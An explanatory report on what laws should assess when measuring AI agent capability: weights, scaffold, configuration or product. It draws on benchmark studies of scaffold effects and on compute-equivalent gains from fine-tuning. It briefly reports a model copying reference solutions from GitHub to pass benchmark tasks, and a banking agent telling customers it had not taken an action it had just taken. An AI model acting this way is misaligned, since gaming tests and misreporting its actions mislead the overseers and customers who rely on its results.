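# Model, product or configuration: what the law should assess when it measures the capability of AI agents

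## What parts make up an AI agent, and which of them could a law assess?

An AI agent is software that works on a task over several steps and chooses each step based on what happened in the one before. Its main part is a trained model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The other parts are instructions, a program that calls the model repeatedly, connections to other software, stored notes, and limits on what the agent may do. Different companies often supply these parts, and most of the parts can change after the model's developer has tested and released it. A government that wants to base legal duties on an agent's capability therefore has to decide exactly what to assess.

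In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells factories a purchasing agent that monitors stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, compares them and places orders. The firm didn't train its own model. It pays a large AI developer for access to one, which the developer used 5×10^25 FLOP to train. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and some laws use the number of these operations to measure how much computing went into training a model.

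### The layers of an agent

Suppose a factory is running out of steel bolts. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that lets it work in steps, call tools and keep memory, receives the stock alert and assembles a block of text. This text contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the firm, such as a rule to get at least three quotes), the alert, and a note from the agent's memory that one supplier's spring delivery was late. The model turns the text into a reply using its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations) together determine its output.

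The reply might be a request to use a tool, such as a query to a supplier's price list. Nothing happens outside the agent until the scaffold has checked the request against the agent's permissions, which might allow orders up to €5,000 and require a human signature above that. The scaffold then runs the query and feeds the prices back to the model, and the loop starts again. The loop ends when the order has gone out or the agent has used up its inference budget, which is the computing, tokens (fragments of words) or time the model may use on a task. Inference means using a model, as opposed to training it.

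The firm may also have done some fine-tuning, that is, further training of an existing model, which changes its weights or adds trained parameters to them. Say it used several thousand past orders, so that the agent copes better with odd part numbers. What the firm started from is the base model, which here means the model as its developer supplies it, before anyone builds an agent around it. (Engineers also use "base model" for one that has had only its first, large training run, which is a different thing.)

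*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, describes an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, a model M plus a harness H. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness", but this survey uses the word for nearly everything that isn't the model. Its harness has six parts: what the model can see, how the software assembles the model's text, the loop, the available actions, the stored state, and a layer of checks that includes permission gates and budget control. M can also stand for several models, perhaps an expensive one for planning and a cheaper one for routine steps, and the harness then selects which one acts next. An agent may therefore have no single model for a regulator to assess.

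The layers differ in who has a hand on them and in how easily they move. For the purchasing agent, a typical split looks like this:

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Can it change without retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer publishes them | Generally no, though the firm can switch to another model version |
| Fine-tuned additions | Whoever commissions the extra training, here the firm | Making one takes training; attaching or removing it does not |
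| System prompt | The firm | Yes, by editing text |
| Scaffold | The firm, or the outside supplier of a ready-made framework | Yes, by a software update |
| Tools | The firm chooses them; other companies run many of them | Yes, sometimes without the firm knowing |
| Permissions | The firm sets the range, the factory sets limits within it | Yes, at once |
| Memory | The firm decides what the agent stores; the factory's data fills it | Yes, it changes with every use |
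| Inference budget | The firm and the factory, who pay for it, within the developer's caps | Yes, by changing a number |

Six of the eight layers can change while the trained numbers stay the same, and the model's developer controls few of those six. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe the same division of control as an accountability problem. They write that a deployed agent may combine a base model, a framework for running it, plugins, a retrieval system, memory specific to one user and sub-agents, with different contributors behind them. The person meant to supervise the agent may see only the final output when the event that mattered happened in an earlier tool call, and another company may hold the logs. The paper is based on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, so it offers informed judgement about where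 problems lie but no measurement of how often they occur.

A configuration is a specific combination of model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and inference budget. If the firm raises the agent's spending limit or gives it a web browser, it has a new configuration. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after the large training run, whether by fine-tuning, a better scaffold, new tools or a bigger inference budget.

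Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. It is necessary because weights do nothing by themselves. To get any answer, a tester needs at least an input and a limit on the length of the reply. To see how the model performs as an agent, the tester also needs a scaffold and tools. Any test of "the model" therefore involves choosing some of the other layers, and if the tester chooses poorly, the score may understate what a later builder gets out of the same weights.

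### Where the model stops

Lawyers and engineers both talk about "the model" and "the system", often without defining the boundary between them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for that boundary in existing definitions. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the latter described a model merely as part of a system. The search leaned towards English-language and European material, so these counts are weak evidence of how, for instance, Chinese law draws the distinction.

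Their own proposal, published in March 2026, is deliberately narrow. An AI model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any further components. They use "configuration" more loosely here, to mean the settings and connections between the parts. Architecture has to count as part of the model because the parameters are just numbers, and they can't compute anything until the architecture specifies how to multiply and add them. An agent, with its memory, tools and loop, is clearly a system under these definitions.

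To decide whether a part of an AI system belongs to a model, Sun and colleagues started from a description by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose vocabulary many AI laws have borrowed. The OECD (2024) described a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, with parameters that change during development and usually stay fixed once the model is in use. Sun and colleagues reduce the three criteria in this description to two. A part belongs to a model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

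The weights of the purchasing agent's model clearly count as a model under this test. The system prompt does not, because it is text given to the model as input and was not produced by training, though it may shape everything the agent does. A retrieval database doesn't count either, because it holds data and no trained parameters. If the firm stores its supplier contracts in one, the software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so the database may still be part of the system. Sun and colleagues place training data within the scope of the model because it shaped the parameters. They treat the database lookup as plain retrieval, which is a little too simple, because many retrieval tools use a small trained model to find the right passages. That component would count as a model under the same test.

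Some filters are simple rules, such as one that blocks any order containing a word from a list. Others have trained parameters, such as one that learned from examples to recognise fraudulent invoices. Sun and colleagues mark trained filters as part of a model "in some cases", but elsewhere in the same paper they class output filters as system components. These statements are consistent if a trained filter is a small model of its own, separate from the main model but within the same system. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as a single model only when the parts produce one inference jointly and can't do so separately, and a fraud filter can work alone.

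The same rule makes a fine-tuning adapter part of the model. One layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with less computation, leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of eight together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Although the adapter is small, it counts as part of the model because training produced it, it does nothing without the base model, and the firm can permanently add BA into W, after which no separate adapter exists.

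If the firm wants the agent to favour suppliers with short delivery times, it can say so in the system prompt or train an adapter on orders that show the preference. Buyers might not notice any difference. Under the test, though, the adapter changes the model, while the prompt changes only the system, because the test classifies a part by what it is made of and ignores how much it alters behaviour. Sun and colleagues accept this limitation. They don't claim to settle when a modification is big enough to create a new model, and they note that a little fine-tuning can shift behaviour a lot, for example by removing safety guardrails, while a large update may shift it less. Changes outside the model can still have legal consequences. A Shanghai court convicted the developers of the Chinese app AlienChat partly over changes to system prompts.

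Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an agent are parts of the system or external resources it uses. A law assessing the purchasing agent would have to settle whether the assessment covers a supplier's price server, which the supplier owns and can alter overnight.

### How the line became blurred

Sun and colleagues trace much of the vagueness to the OECD's own drafting. The OECD's 2019 text *The technical landscape*, which follows a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes an AI system as having sensors that collect data, operational logic that determines what to do, and actuators that act on the surroundings. The model is a representation of the system's environment. On that view, a purchasing system's model would represent the market (who sells bolts, at what price, how reliably), and the system would use it to choose a supplier.

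A language model can't be divided that way, because the same weights store the agent's information about bolts and generate the decision to buy them. Even in 2019 the definition fit some systems poorly. The OECD drafters described AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go, as having a "model of actions", which is more a way of choosing moves than a representation of the board.

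The OECD's classification framework (2022) kept the old wording, which describes models as "actionable representations" of the environment, and added that models also "interact with" environments. Sun and colleagues object that acting belongs to the system, because a model that plays a game outputs probabilities for each move and other software makes the move. They also note that the 2022 diagram replaces the "operational logic" of the 2019 diagram with "AI model", so inputs run from the environment straight into the model, with no clear place for the software that gathers and prepares them. The OECD said it merged the elements around the model for simplification.

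The loss was tolerable for the framework's purpose, which was to help policymakers describe an AI application in its setting. The OECD even stressed in the framework that most deployed systems combine several models and that a system can gain capabilities after deployment. The loss becomes a problem when someone has to rely on the boundary.

OECD member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and an explanatory memorandum followed in March (OECD, 2024). The memorandum treats the model mainly as a component that makes inferences, but Sun and colleagues find that it uses "model" in five ways: a component of a system, a representation of something, any mapping from inputs to outputs, a simulation of how the environment will respond, and the rule by which a program picks its actions. Under the broadest of these, the mapping from inputs to outputs, the entire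 purchasing agent could be described as a model, including its scaffold. The OECD had deliberately kept questions of liability out of its definition, but legislators then built on its vocabulary to assign duties, most prominently in the EU AI Act, which places separate obligations on the providers of models and of systems.

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) maps the features that people most often attribute to agents onto the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system.

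Developers' documentation has moved in the same direction. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its uses and its test results. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 in 2020, then switched to the title "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. The newer title is still in use, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Sun and colleagues think the titles changed because the products grew from bare models into bundles with filters and other components. But the title doesn't reliably indicate what the document covers. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though that card describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues accept companies selling a bundle as a "model", as long as someone identifiable is responsible for each duty. They also support a proposal that providers should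 state in their documentation where they consider their model's boundary to be.

### Four things a law could assess

A law could assess the weights, meaning the trained model as the developer supplies it, regardless of what others build with it. It could assess the product, which here is the purchasing agent that the firm sells to factories. It could assess a configuration, in which case the result applies to one model version with a stated scaffold, tools, permissions and inference budget. Or it could assess the company, by examining how the developer or the firm tests, secures and changes what it makes.

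## How much does the scaffold change what the same model can do?

A law that assesses only a model's weights works best if the model performs about equally well in any software a firm might build around it. Several teams have tested this, most of them in 2026, by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The differences they report for a single model range from under one percentage point to nearly 48.

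### Large gaps

Much of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and is graded by automated tests that check whether the change works. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that runs the same models in different scaffolds, uses a smaller version of this set. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects HAL's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% in one called HAL Generalist. Between the same two scaffolds, GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. SWE-Agent is designed for software work, whereas HAL Generalist has to handle any kind of task.

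On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same collection, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The 9.5-point difference from changing the scaffold was larger than the 4.9-point range among six leading models in the standard scaffold.

Leaderboard figures like these come from teams that differ in budget and effort, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They put three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) into three scaffolds and ran each combination twice on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The bare scaffold could not shorten a long history, retry a failed tool call or check the result. The middle one could do the first two, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Switching scaffolds changed GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other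 two models' scores by 8.5 points each, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. But their design favours that conclusion, because they picked three models that a leaderboard ranked close together and built three scaffolds to differ widely. Few companies would sell the bare scaffold, and without it the other two differ by 9, 5 or 1.5 points, depending on the model. That difference is still larger than the gap between models in some cases, but no longer in all. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their ratio holds elsewhere.

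A comparison of finished products would be more relevant to a regulator, and *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It tests eight models in four scaffolds that people already use, on 67 office tasks in fields such as commerce, law and manufacturing, with instructions and documents in ten languages. A score of 1 means the files the agent produced passed every check.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
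|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.801 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.758 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 |

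Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first of eight in Claude Code and sixth of eight in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, while GLM-5.1's rank hardly changes. Claude Code is the best scaffold for three of the models, Hermes for three and Codex for two. A model does not always do best in its own developer's scaffold. GPT-5.5 does better in Hermes than in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 does marginally better in Hermes than in Claude Code.

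Each number in the table is the best of three runs, so small differences mean little. The large gap between Claude Code and Codex for Claude Opus 4.8 looks real, but part of it comes from unreliability. When Li and colleagues instead took the best of the three attempts at each task, the gap shrank from 0.225 to 0.141, so the model could do some tasks in Codex that it usually failed there.

The most publicised gap comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which places agents in interactive environments with no stated rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two setups. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

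GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model ran at maximum reasoning effort in the Standard setup but only at high effort with the adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so extra effort is unlikely to explain the higher score. The run with the adapter also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

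In November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It reached that score with an adapter. On the Standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

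OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers, puzzled by the model's low scores, switched on one setting that retains its reasoning and another that condenses long conversations, which tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize published both the higher and the lower score for GPT-6 Astra.

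According to ARC Prize, the adapter used for the 99.9% score adds no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, most of which the Standard setup discards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right to credit the score to the software, because the model produced that reasoning. A company that builds a product on the model can use the same settings, so the higher score is the better guide to what such a product could do.

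### Small gaps

Other experiments found that the scaffold made little difference for some models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models with published weights in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's best and worst results was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

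Dan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation across all attempts, pass or fail, was associated with each factor. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

Almost every combination of model and scaffold solved at least 90% of the tasks, which left little room for the scaffold to matter. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of about 22 percentage points, though 51 tasks is a small sample. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold. An easy test can therefore hide a scaffold's effect on a weaker model, but the scaffold seemed to make little difference to the stronger model even on the hardest tasks.

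In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether changing an agent's scaffold affects its results more than running it again. This matters because an unchanged agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the typical result on 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run, while changing the model altered it on 26%.

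On the 445 easier tasks that could be scored, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds fell within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every scaffold. Results for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, varied even less. Removing the file-editing tools from Claude Code, removing the command line, and going back to a year-old release each changed its result by at most one task.

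GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. If a test gave every agent the same token limit, this difference in cost could lead to a difference in score.

Liu and Han also draw on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, whose results support the same conclusion. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of the scores come from single runs, so some of the 4.9-point difference may be due to chance.

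Even this experiment had exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, in both runs. The best scaffold again depended on the model, and for DeepSeek it also depended on the tasks, because OpenCode's lead nearly disappeared on the larger set.

### Why the studies disagree

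Some of the disagreement comes from how the scaffold's effect is calculated. The scaffold seems to matter far more in *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) than in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. *MedicalHarness* ran five models with published weights in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The tasks included clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, work with clinical data, and insurance paperwork in a web browser. The model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the pairing of model and scaffold for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

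This 12% is forty times the 0.3% from Dan and colleagues, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Dan and colleagues divided up the variation between individual attempts, most of which comes from task difficulty and luck. Wang and colleagues first averaged each run over all the tasks of one kind, which removes most of that variation. A fairer comparison sets the scaffold's share against the model's within each study. The scaffold's share is about a ninth of the model's in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and about a fifth in *MedicalHarness*.

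Whether scaffolds or models matter more also depends on which scaffolds and models a researcher compares, so studies with opposite results can both be correct. Zhang and colleagues compared similar models in deliberately unequal scaffolds and found that scaffolds matter more. Agents' Last Exam compared twelve models with a wider spread of ability, and in its results models matter more.

The largest gaps, though, mostly arise because something in the scaffold stopped the model from finishing. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold, running the same model, scored 19.1% when the researchers had connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they had connected it properly. That 54-point difference is about twice the widest gap between any two of the five scaffolds in the study. OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B appears to have a similar cause. When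 the model's reply hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With a larger limit, some of them succeeded, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

*MedicalHarness* contains the best test of this explanation, because Wang and colleagues recorded whether each attempt at the calculation and patient-history tasks ended with an answer. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task type, scaffolds differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were. The share of attempts with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points, but on questions that the model answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one model, a scaffold called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation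 attempts.

The pattern is even stronger for very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold of the same name for models that run on a laptop. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three rival scaffolds. The rivals mostly failed by stopping early rather than by giving wrong answers. With this model, 53 of their 54 attempts stopped within two minutes, although they had ninety minutes or more. Mingbird checks whether the promised files exist and doesn't let the model declare the work finished if they don't. When Wang and Huang switched off five of its six checks, the score on a separate set of tasks fell by 0.152. They were testing their own product, on Windows, against rivals designed for large models and other operating systems, so the size of its lead is somewhat doubtful, though the early stopping is harder to dispute.

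The gap is usually large between a good scaffold and a poor or badly connected one, and small among mature scaffolds. HAL Generalist, the minimal connection, ARC-AGI-3's Standard setup and the bare scaffold of Zhang and colleagues all left out something the agent needed. Dan and colleagues found the smallest differences, after first repairing the test machines on which Pi or OpenCode wouldn't install.

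The explanation doesn't cover everything, because Claude Opus 4.8 lost 0.225 in moving from one to the other of Claude Code and Codex, which are both mature products. In *MedicalHarness*, GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex or Hermes. A scaffold can evidently work well with most models and badly with one. Hermes, for example, makes a model search for its tools before using them. Turning this feature off raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on twelve browser tasks. Training may also play a part. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. Li and colleagues don't establish which of these causes, if any, explains Claude Opus 4.8's drop.

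The reassuring results also come from a fairly narrow kind of work. Most of the tasks involve repairing software, where a strong model with a command line already has nearly everything it needs. Liu and Han found equally small differences in spreadsheet editing and data analysis, but they tried only one model. They also cut off the internet, as did Dan and colleagues. Before Dan and colleagues blocked access, a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. The copying was cheating, but it shows that changing a single permission can change a score more than changing the scaffold did in the same project.

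### Scaffolds that do the work themselves

A scaffold can also make a weak model look strong. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their earlier benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, try again after errors, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this and the model only filled in a few blanks. Two leading models averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

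The researchers then had the models do this work themselves and checked their lists against the true records. In the original scaffold, all seven models had submitted identical, perfect lists on the task of removing duplicates. After the change, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The comparison covers one task with five repetitions, so the exact scores don't matter much, but noise doesn't explain a drop from 1.0 to zero.

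The perfect score is worthless to a regulator assessing Llama's weights, but it is correct for one assessing a product that collects trade records, because a customer who buys that product gets clean records every time. The purchasing agent from the earlier example could likewise combine a cheap model with careful code and do the job as well as an expensive model would.

### Following rules

The experiments so far measure whether an agent can do a task, but a legislator may care just as much about whether it follows the rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. Four models with published weights each handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 conversations.

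One scaffold looked up all the relevant facts in advance and asked the model for a single decision. In another, the model called tools step by step with the bank's whole manual in view. The other three varied this loop. In one, the model had to search the manual. In another, it also received a long customer history. In the last, a second copy of the same model reviewed every action and message before it took effect.

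Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. But one model handled 93.6% correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search the manual, which moved it from first to last among the four models. For another model, the scaffold made no detectable difference. The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agent refuse legitimate requests more often. No scaffold fixed the most common failure, miscounting days. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it presumably made the same mistakes with dates.

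These were mid-sized models with their reasoning switched off, and the statistical test of whether scaffolds affect different models differently fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites contrary evidence from two studies. In one, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, and in the other, coding agents broke rules equally often in three scaffolds. The first study scored answers to questions, which gives a scaffold fewer chances to help or hinder than a bank where the agent moves money, but that can't explain the second study's result. Overall, the evidence suggests that a scaffold can change how well an agent follows rules, but that nobody can yet predict when it will.

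### What a test with one scaffold can establish

Suppose a law placed extra duties on any model that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. (No law does this.) The law would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra if the model were tested with the adapter, where it scores 100%, but not if it were tested in the Standard setup, where it scores 70.3%. The weights are the same in both cases, so such a threshold means little unless the law also specifies which scaffold the tester must use.

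A test with one scaffold is much better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model passes a threshold in some scaffold, and the model rather than the scaffold's own code did the work, then the weights have the capability and someone else can probably get the same result. If the model falls short, the weights may lack the capability or the scaffold may have been inadequate, and the score doesn't show which. Unfortunately, for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, it is more useful to know that a capability is absent.

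Prescribing one standard scaffold is cheap, lets other testers repeat the test, and puts every developer under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues accept it as a valid way to compare models, as long as readers understand that the ranking holds only for that scaffold. But a single scaffold can favour some models over others. If a regulator had chosen Codex for the office tasks in *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 would have looked weaker than GLM-5.1. With Claude Code, it would have looked like the most capable of the eight models. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for whichever scaffold made their models look harmless.

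Testing a model in its developer's own scaffold avoids some bad pairings, but a developer that wants a low score has little reason to connect the two well. A better way to measure capability would be to test the model in two or three scaffolds, including the developer's own, and count the highest score. The experiments by Liu and Han and by Dan and colleagues suggest that, for coding at least, the same model's scores in a few well-connected scaffolds usually differ by about 5 points or less, so a fourth or fifth scaffold might add little. Some scores differed by 8 to 14 points, which is a reason not to treat a score just below a threshold as clearly below it.

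Reading the logs would help more than trying another scaffold. Nearly all of the big failures were visible there, such as attempts that ended with no answer, replies cut off at a length limit, or agents that quit with most of their time unused. A tester who finds many of these should fix the scaffold and run the test again before concluding anything about the model. Even then, the result measures what the model can do with that year's scaffolds, before any gains from further fine-tuning or a larger inference budget.

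Rule-following should be tested with the scaffold that is actually in use, because a bank's customers deal with whichever one the bank has installed. The highest score across scaffolds is the right measure for a capability that a law is meant to catch, but not for safety. In Huyut's experiment, a good result with the reviewer was weak evidence of how the same model would behave without one. The tester also has to check what the agent did, because in an exploratory analysis of the violations, the agent told the customer in 26% of cases that it had not taken the action it had just taken. Compliance with some rules doesn't depend on the model at all. The purchasing agent respects its €5,000 limit because the scaffold blocks larger orders, and no test of the weights could show whether that block works.

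## How much do fine-tuning and larger inference budgets add after release?

A firm with a good scaffold can still improve its agent by training the model further or letting it use more tokens on each task. The firm behind the purchasing agent might do both, using past orders as training data and raising the token limit for difficult suppliers. Neither change would noticeably increase the model's total training compute, which several laws use to decide which models need scrutiny.

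### Converting an improvement into training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ operations to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

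One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its training took about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, while GPT-3's took about 3.1×10^23, roughly 20 times as much. With the tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on factual questions, arithmetic and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

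Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from other researchers' published results. These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests, none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
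| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker pick one | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an early agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. These figures are now out of date because current models already reason step by step and call tools when released, so a firm can't add those gains again. Some of the figures were doubtful even in 2023. One extrapolation for a maths model produced a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models,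 it shrank.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP, and a firm then fine-tunes it, with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The model now has the ability expected of one trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the fine-tuning used 0.1% of the original compute, the recorded total rises only to 3.003×10^24, which is still well below the threshold. The firm has also used far less than the third of the original compute at which EU guidance starts to treat a modifier as a provider.

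The example assumes that the gain holds at this model size, although some techniques help large models more than small ones. It also assumes that the gain holds across the abilities relevant to the law, although many enhancements help with only one kind of task. More training compute must also still improve performance on that task, because otherwise C′ becomes enormous and the gain is meaningless. The example compares the enhanced model with a larger model that has no enhancement. Anyone who paid for 3×10^25 FLOP would probably fine-tune the larger model too, so the smaller one would match the larger model without enhancements but not the product built on it. The firm also can't count on a second tenfold enhancement to bring the total gain to a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

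Agents pose a worse problem because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues declined to calculate a gain for many scaffolds for this reason.

Later work has done more to refine the unit than to update the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the unit to training methods and treats the gain as a function of scale, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. A single multiplier therefore gives the gain at only one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold each year. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concludes that the data can't yet support good forecasts, partly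 because nobody has properly defined the "average task" that such a number would describe. It proposes testing dangerous capabilities directly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This timing fits the view that improvements after the first large training run now matter more, but it can't separate their effect from that of everything else the developers changed.

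### Fine-tuning for the worst case

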